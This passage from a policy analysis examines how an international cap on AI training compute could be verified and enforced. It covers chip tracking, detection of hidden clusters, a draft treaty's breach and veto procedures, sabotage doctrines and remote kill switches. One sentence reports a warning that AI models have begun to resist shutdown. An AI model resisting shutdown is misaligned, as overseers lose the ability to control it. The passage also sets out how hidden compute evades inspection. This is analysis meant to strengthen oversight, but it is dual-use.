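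| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable with little preparation, but unreliable if everyone involved is loyal |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the groups can train one model together | Likely needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the chips are doing the work their owner declared | Needs more research and testing |
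| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run, and perhaps where it is | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

Slow connections between groups of chips are a promising way to limit training because training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the owner's code. A new training method that needed less communication would weaken this check.

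Another approach resembles a financial audit. The owner of a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the owner shows that the unverified time was too short for a violation. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a site has 10,000 H100s. The chips provide 3.65 million chip-days a year, and a run at the cap needs about 11,700. If the owner could combine all the unverified time into one run, inspectors would have to verify about 99.7% of the year's use. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to verify only 68%. A low cap is therefore much harder to verify this way, even at a known site.

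Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They would need valuable code and data to do this, so both sides would need a computing facility they trusted not to leak them. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance on its own: chip security features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They also say a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until research advances substantially.

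Development time depends on the tool. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type of secure add-on processor would take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues think strong security inside the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop.

Until then, the draft has a crude but dependable fallback. If inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this enough to prevent violations at declared sites. But the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment, possibly because of a weakness in the inspectors' methods rather than anything the owner did.

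### Finding undeclared chips

Switching off chips works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Register by | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
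| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Getting difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The draft gives conflicting deadlines for the last step. Its main text requires states to register and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, but the appendix with this timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. On day 200, a state with an unregistered cluster of 50 chips would be in breach under the main text but on schedule under the appendix. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that spreading registration over time gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

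Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Below that, a data centre looks more like an ordinary building. These estimates assume nobody is trying hard to hide the site. If a state does try, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smallest of those could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day.

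Sales records help to trace AI chips to their owners. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tying them to particular companies. The rest belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Epoch had located facilities holding just 15% of the total, but it looked only for large facilities and used public sources. An intelligence agency, or a government with legal powers over its own companies, could locate more of the chips.

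Smuggled chips are a particular problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If so, the Chinese government might not know where all of them are, so an undeclared cluster wouldn't prove that the government was cheating.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. If this worked perfectly, the number of hidden chips couldn't grow, and inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. But the first inventory would have to be very accurate. If each of the 20.2 million chips were roughly equal to an H100, 10,000 missing chips would be only about one in 2,000.

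### Whether such limits can be verified at all

Sceptics argue that these gaps make an agreement worthless, because the side that obeys would fall behind a rival that trains in secret. They have a strong case against a low cap meant to last for decades, because better algorithms keep shrinking the cluster needed for a violation, and smaller clusters are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* reviews eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones, even though it predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail first.

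Scher and Thiergart nevertheless conclude that many agreements on AI could probably be verified, even if governments needed them very soon. They concede that the vast majority of the methods they examine would take years to develop, but argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Access is politically difficult, however. As in Iraq, a state may refuse it for fear of spying, and an AI data centre may hold both military work and a company's most valuable secrets.

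The sceptics' case is weaker against a higher cap. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with just over a day to reach 10²⁴. That would leave more time for a whistleblower to come forward or for satellite images to reveal the cooling equipment. The parties could start with a cap they could check and lower it as their tools improved. But a cap of 10²⁶ would allow much more capable models, and developers would be able to train better models within it every year. The parties to an early agreement would therefore have to choose between a cap they can verify and one that is clearly safe.

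### What companies and governments have offered so far

AI companies have shown some interest in slowing down together, but with conditions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

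Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first of these, and OpenAI promised to match it. Outside evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but their presence doesn't limit training.

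Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a new dialogue, which would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the deal. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but a treaty that limited "superintelligence" would need a single definition of the term.

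An incident channel resembles part of the second stage in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it doesn't include the advance notice of large training runs that they place in the same stage. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online systems in either country.

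Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, with the talks still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

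A cap on training would go much further, and Washington has shown little interest in one. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of that summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives the United States a lead to protect and China little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

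## How a breach claim would be handled under a staged AI limit

A limit on AI training needs a faster breach procedure than older treaties had, because a hidden cluster of chips can complete a training run in weeks. Scher and colleagues include one in their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead and other states could join.

### From a notice of concern to a ruling

If the United States suspected that China had an undeclared data centre, it would send China a notice of concern under Article XI, with copies to the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a similar request. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

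If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the United States can take it to the Council. The Council may ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. Once it orders an inspection, China has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

That should be enough to keep a large cluster in place. For example, 20,000 H100s fill about 2,500 eight-chip servers, which nobody could truck away unseen in a day. But the operator could probably erase the record of what the chips were doing long before inspectors arrived. It therefore helps that Article V makes the undeclared cluster itself a breach, whatever it was running.

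If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, restrict its AI work or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military force. The list doesn't expressly include deleting a model the violator has already trained.

### What an accused great power can block

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and under Article III it can act only if both agree. The article makes no exception for a member accused of a breach, so either country could block a finding against itself, the inspection that might support the finding, and any penalty. Either could also veto an order from the technical body to switch off chips whose use that body can't verify. Even a member that agreed to an inspection could reject individual inspectors, since both the accuser and the accused have to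 approve the team.

The procedure could produce a finding against a third country if the United States and China both wanted one. But that country could not get a finding against either of them, and each of them could shield an ally.

Scher and colleagues propose this design because a small Council can change the rules quickly, and because they expect the two leading AI powers to have an outsized say whatever the agreement's terms. They also think powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security. Each of the two leading powers would run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learns, so neither would depend on the Council for the facts.

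The deadlines of hours and days were set in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before using force. But those deadlines apply only to the accused state's replies and to site access after the Council has ordered an inspection. The Council has no deadline for ruling, and if its two members disagree, there will be no ruling.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets up a different Council, with 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides most questions by majority, so eight votes could send inspectors into China or the United States. The accused country would keep its vote but have no veto. Any six members could still block a decision by staying away, because the Council needs ten present. The lack of a veto could put off great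 powers, as it did with Baruch's plan of 1946.

Barring the accused from voting in a two-member Council would leave the accuser as the only judge. A better change would be to let each party order a few challenge inspections without a vote, so that the Council would have to agree only on penalties. The draft already limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would prevent the worst harassment.

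Until then, an accuser has one mild unilateral remedy. If China blocked an inspection, American inspectors could withhold the written approval that any Chinese run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs. Scher and colleagues don't present this as a penalty, but it would be quick and easy to reverse. China could respond by withholding approval for American runs, and both countries would then lose some useful research.

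### Force on "credible evidence"

Unilateral action is the main remedy left against an accused great power that uses its veto. Article XII lets any party take protective actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working, or is about to work, towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions may include cyberattacks, chip seizures and strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

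The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it doesn't have to publish the evidence. The agreement also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is seeking superintelligence, so the accuser has to show only that the prohibited run took place.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a danger regardless of what a treaty allowed. They think a written rule makes the threat clearer and allows the agreement to limit the use of force. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025.

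These precedents also count against the article. Inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years. In Iran, inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025. A strike can therefore end the inspections that would show whether it worked or was justified.

The safeguards depend on the same Council, which reviews each protective action. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. The parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions that meet the article's conditions. A wrongly accused state would reply that the conditions hadn't been met, and nobody could rule on that either.

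The legal basis is weak too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how early a threatened state may act, and a training run is far from being an armed attack.

Scher and colleagues are probably right that a frightened government would act whether or not a treaty allowed it. But "credible evidence" is a low standard for a strike on a nuclear-armed state. In the earlier example, a single alarm was correct 64% of the time, and a government might well have called that alarm credible.

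### Why leaving doesn't help an honest party

A party can withdraw from the draft agreement if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Council has approved, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it is still subject to protective actions if it pursues superintelligence.

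Scher and colleagues want to stop a state from joining an agreement, building up its chip industry and then leaving to race. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The rule works badly for a party that wants to leave because the other side is cheating. If the United States left after discovering a secret Chinese cluster, it would have to give up its own chips while China kept both its declared and hidden ones. A government in that position would probably ignore the notice period. The draft could pause the duty to surrender chips while inspectors examine a serious complaint from the withdrawing state, as long as that state's chips stay under monitoring.

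### Sabotage without a finding

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system with no joint finding of a breach. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival, either because the rival might lose control of its AI or might use a powerful one against them. Fear of having a project disabled would keep everyone from trying to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

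Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a system like this may emerge by default. They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and the secret corruption of a rival's model, and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. For the system to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. If only one side can sabotage the other, it can stop the other's project and continue its own.

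This approach improves on the draft agreement because no one can use a veto to protect a cheat. Quiet sabotage can also do less damage than a public accusation. If A corrupts one of B's training runs because of a false alarm, B loses some weeks of work and may never know why.

But B also never gets a chance to clear itself. Without an agreed cap, A decides for itself which projects are too dangerous, and B can't be sure what will provoke an attack. A state that wants to protect its lead can sabotage a rival's harmless project and claim self-defence.

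*Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits deterrence with slowing both sides down, but says that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* describes the standoff as an uneasy balance that could lead to open war, and calls for an agreement instead. Sabotage is still possible under an agreement, as Article XII shows, but the agreement can give an accused state a few days to answer first.

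### Switching off each other's chips

Another way to avoid the veto is to build the penalty into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention three options that they left out of the main draft to keep its deterrence minimal. In the first, the United States and China install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either can permanently shut down the other's. In the second, new chips need regular approval from several parties to keep working. In the third, states move important AI facilities to other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

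The draft itself does allow for remote deactivation, but only by the Council, so an accused member could veto it.

If each side could shut off the other's chips, that would discourage some false accusations, because B could respond to one by shutting off A's chips. The deterrent is weaker if one side has much less to lose. If A has 5,000 chips and B has 100,000, A might accept a complete shutdown on both sides.

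The switches also don't cover secret chips, which matter most in a dispute about cheating. A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would presumably have no foreign switch. If A and B shut off all of each other's declared chips, that cluster would become more valuable.

Governments may refuse such switches anyway. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) notes that the Biden administration worried that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. An administration with those worries would hardly give Beijing a switch for American data centres. Hackers from a third country might also find a way to use the switch.

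Expiring approvals are safer than a permanent off switch because the chips can start again once the dispute is over. But they have to expire quickly. If a cluster can complete a dangerous amount of training in 12 days, approvals that last a month could expire too late to prevent it.

### Comparing the clocks

Scher and colleagues assume a training speed at which 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 12 days for 10²⁶. They call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so an actual run might take longer. The table shows how much training a hidden cluster could do within various legal time limits.

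| Procedure | Time | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation due under the draft | 5 days | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Earliest guaranteed site access under the draft, if the Council agrees at once | 6 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| American deadline to Russia under the INF Treaty | 60 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Iran deal, from complaint to the return of sanctions | 65 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
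| Notice under general treaty law | 3 months | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Withdrawal notice under the draft | 12 months | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Even the draft's procedure is too slow to prevent a violation of its own cap of 10²⁴. A cluster of 20,000 chips would reach that level in 14 hours, before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. But Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, which leaves more time to respond. If danger begins at 10²⁶, the same cluster would need about 58 days to get there.

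The older procedures would use up all of that time, and the accuser wouldn't have the full 58 days. If *D* is the number of operations needed for a dangerous model, *N* is the number of hidden chips, and the run has been going for *d* days when the accuser notices it, then

days left = *D* ÷ (*N* × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) − *d*

At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips takes about 58 days. If the run started 30 days ago, about 28 days remain to inspect the site and stop the work.

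The time also shrinks as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the full 58 days fall to 19 after one year and just over six after two. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute level at which a policy stops working. A breach procedure also has such a point, and under these assumptions the draft's procedure would reach it in about two years, even if the Council agreed immediately and the accuser noticed the run on its first day.

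Drafters should therefore start with the time inspectors need and choose the cap and the permitted number of chips to fit it. The Iran deal's negotiators did something similar when they set limits meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

### A hidden cluster in month seven

This example uses invented numbers. A and B agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each has 100,000 declared H100-equivalents under inspection and must declare any other large cluster. The cap doubles each year if the review is clean. In month seven, with 165 days left until the first review, A alleges that B has a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents.

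If the claim is true and B starts a secret run on the day of the complaint, the run will reach the cap after about 58 days. By the review it could have done 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than even next year's cap would allow. If the claim is false, the building holds ordinary servers that store video.

The outcome depends on what the agreement allows A to do:

- **Immediate release.** A's own finding frees A from the cap.
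- **Automatic freeze.** The next doubling is on hold. B must admit inspectors within seven days, and they report by day 30. A clean report ends the hold without a vote.
- **Council consensus.** A and B must both agree before anyone can inspect the site or find a breach. Without a finding, the cap doubles on time.
- **Snapback.** After 30 days the cap falls to 5 × 10²⁵ unless the Council votes to keep it at 10²⁶, and A can veto that vote.

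The agreement needs to specify a cap for the snapback to return to, because no cap existed before this one. If a snapback in the first year restored the earlier terms, it would remove the limit altogether.

| Clause | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | A can pass the cap in 12 days, well before B's secret run does | A has a larger model before inspectors can clear B | A party with many chips invents a claim when it is ready to train |
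| Automatic freeze | Inspectors arrive when the run is about 12% of the way to the cap | The inspection ends months before the doubling is due, so the schedule doesn't change | A party that is behind complains just before each review |
| Council consensus | B blocks the inspection and the cap doubles on time | B blocks it again, and nobody clears B | The accused vetoes everything |
| Snapback | A's lawful limit is halved while B's secret run continues | Both lose half their limit, and A can veto its return | A party that is behind holds the leader back indefinitely |

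Releasing A from the limit protects it from falling behind B. But if the main danger is that someone loses control of a powerful AI, A's response makes that danger worse. With launchers, A could restore the balance by matching B, but if A also trains a larger model, it adds a second chance of an accident. A false claim does the same damage if A acts on it, and inspectors can't undo that by clearing B a month later.

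The snapback mainly restricts the wrong party, because A obeys the lower cap while B's hidden cluster was already outside the rules. It would work better if it suspended a benefit for B alone, such as permission to import chips, and restored it automatically once inspectors had cleared B.

The effect of a consensus rule depends on what the Council votes on. Here the Council must agree that there was a breach, so B can block the finding and the cap rises. If the Council instead had to agree that the review was clean, A could block that and keep the cap at 10²⁶ indefinitely. The second rule is safer when the cap is scheduled to rise, but B's secret run would continue, and A would have no lawful way to stop it except under something like Article XII.

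The freeze does best in both versions of the case, although a hold on next year's cap won't by itself stop a run already under way. The freeze works only if B lets the inspectors in, and B might refuse because it is cheating or because the building also holds military secrets.

The agreement could deal with a refusal by requiring B to switch off its 100,000 declared chips from day eight until it lets the inspectors in. Inspectors at the declared sites could see at once whether B had obeyed. If B were cheating, it would lose the use of five times as many chips as it was hiding. If B left the chips on, it would find it much harder to explain this second refusal as a wish to protect secrets. A could then use stronger measures with about 50 days left before the secret run reached the cap.

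This rule would be harsh on an honest B whose building really was secret, so B should be able to offer less intrusive evidence first. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs roughly 20 megawatts, so inspectors might be able to clear a small building by measuring its power supply from outside. If the building used that much power for other reasons, they could look inside a random sample of racks with the screens covered.

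### Claims made for advantage

The parties' relative strength determines which false claims are worth making. A state with 5,000 chips needs about 234 days to reach 10²⁶, while a state with 100,000 needs 12. If the smaller state files a false complaint that delays the next doubling by six months, it loses nothing it could have used, while the larger state has to wait. The larger state would gain more from being released from the cap, because it could then reach next year's limit of 2 × 10²⁶ in 23 days.

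The party in the lead may also want a freeze if its rival is building data centres faster and is about to overtake it. The agreement should therefore allow each party one hold a year and require complaints at least 30 days before a review unless the evidence is new. In the example, an inspection would then finish before the doubling was due. A party whose claim fails could lose its hold for the following year, but only if inspectors find that it misrepresented its evidence. Penalising every failed claim would make honest states afraid to report a real suspicion.

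Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think no clause can solve this problem. They argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. They expect American law to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. They consider meaningful verification of AI limits almost impossible. They also argue that Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty were well known but went unpunished. They want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to chips and develop AI as fast as it can.

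The point about domestic law is serious. A secret American cluster would be more likely than a secret Chinese one to be exposed in court or by a newspaper, so cheating would not be detected at the same rate in both countries. That is a reason to give inspectors access without a Council vote. The argument about Versailles concerns political will, which no drafting can supply, though imposing a smaller penalty would take less of it.

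The export controls they prefer have some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. They cite smuggled servers and rented cloud chips as evidence that a treaty would be impossible to enforce, but both are already ways around export controls. They also warn that AI models have begun to resist being shut down, but export controls would do little about that danger if the model were American.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that, for now, neither country make its precautions depend on concessions from the other. It borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would test its models and adopt safeguards because it saw the danger itself, and the two would compare what they had learned. A false accusation could then damage the talks, but it wouldn't entitle either country to stop taking precautions.

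Parallel action suits measures that help a country whatever its rival does, such as better security against the theft of AI models. It also suits current politics. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress advised against expecting an AI treaty from it, but thought the two governments should share their concerns about losing control of AI. Parallel action works poorly for a strict cap on training, because a government that kept to 10²⁶ FLOP alone would fall behind a rival that trained larger models.
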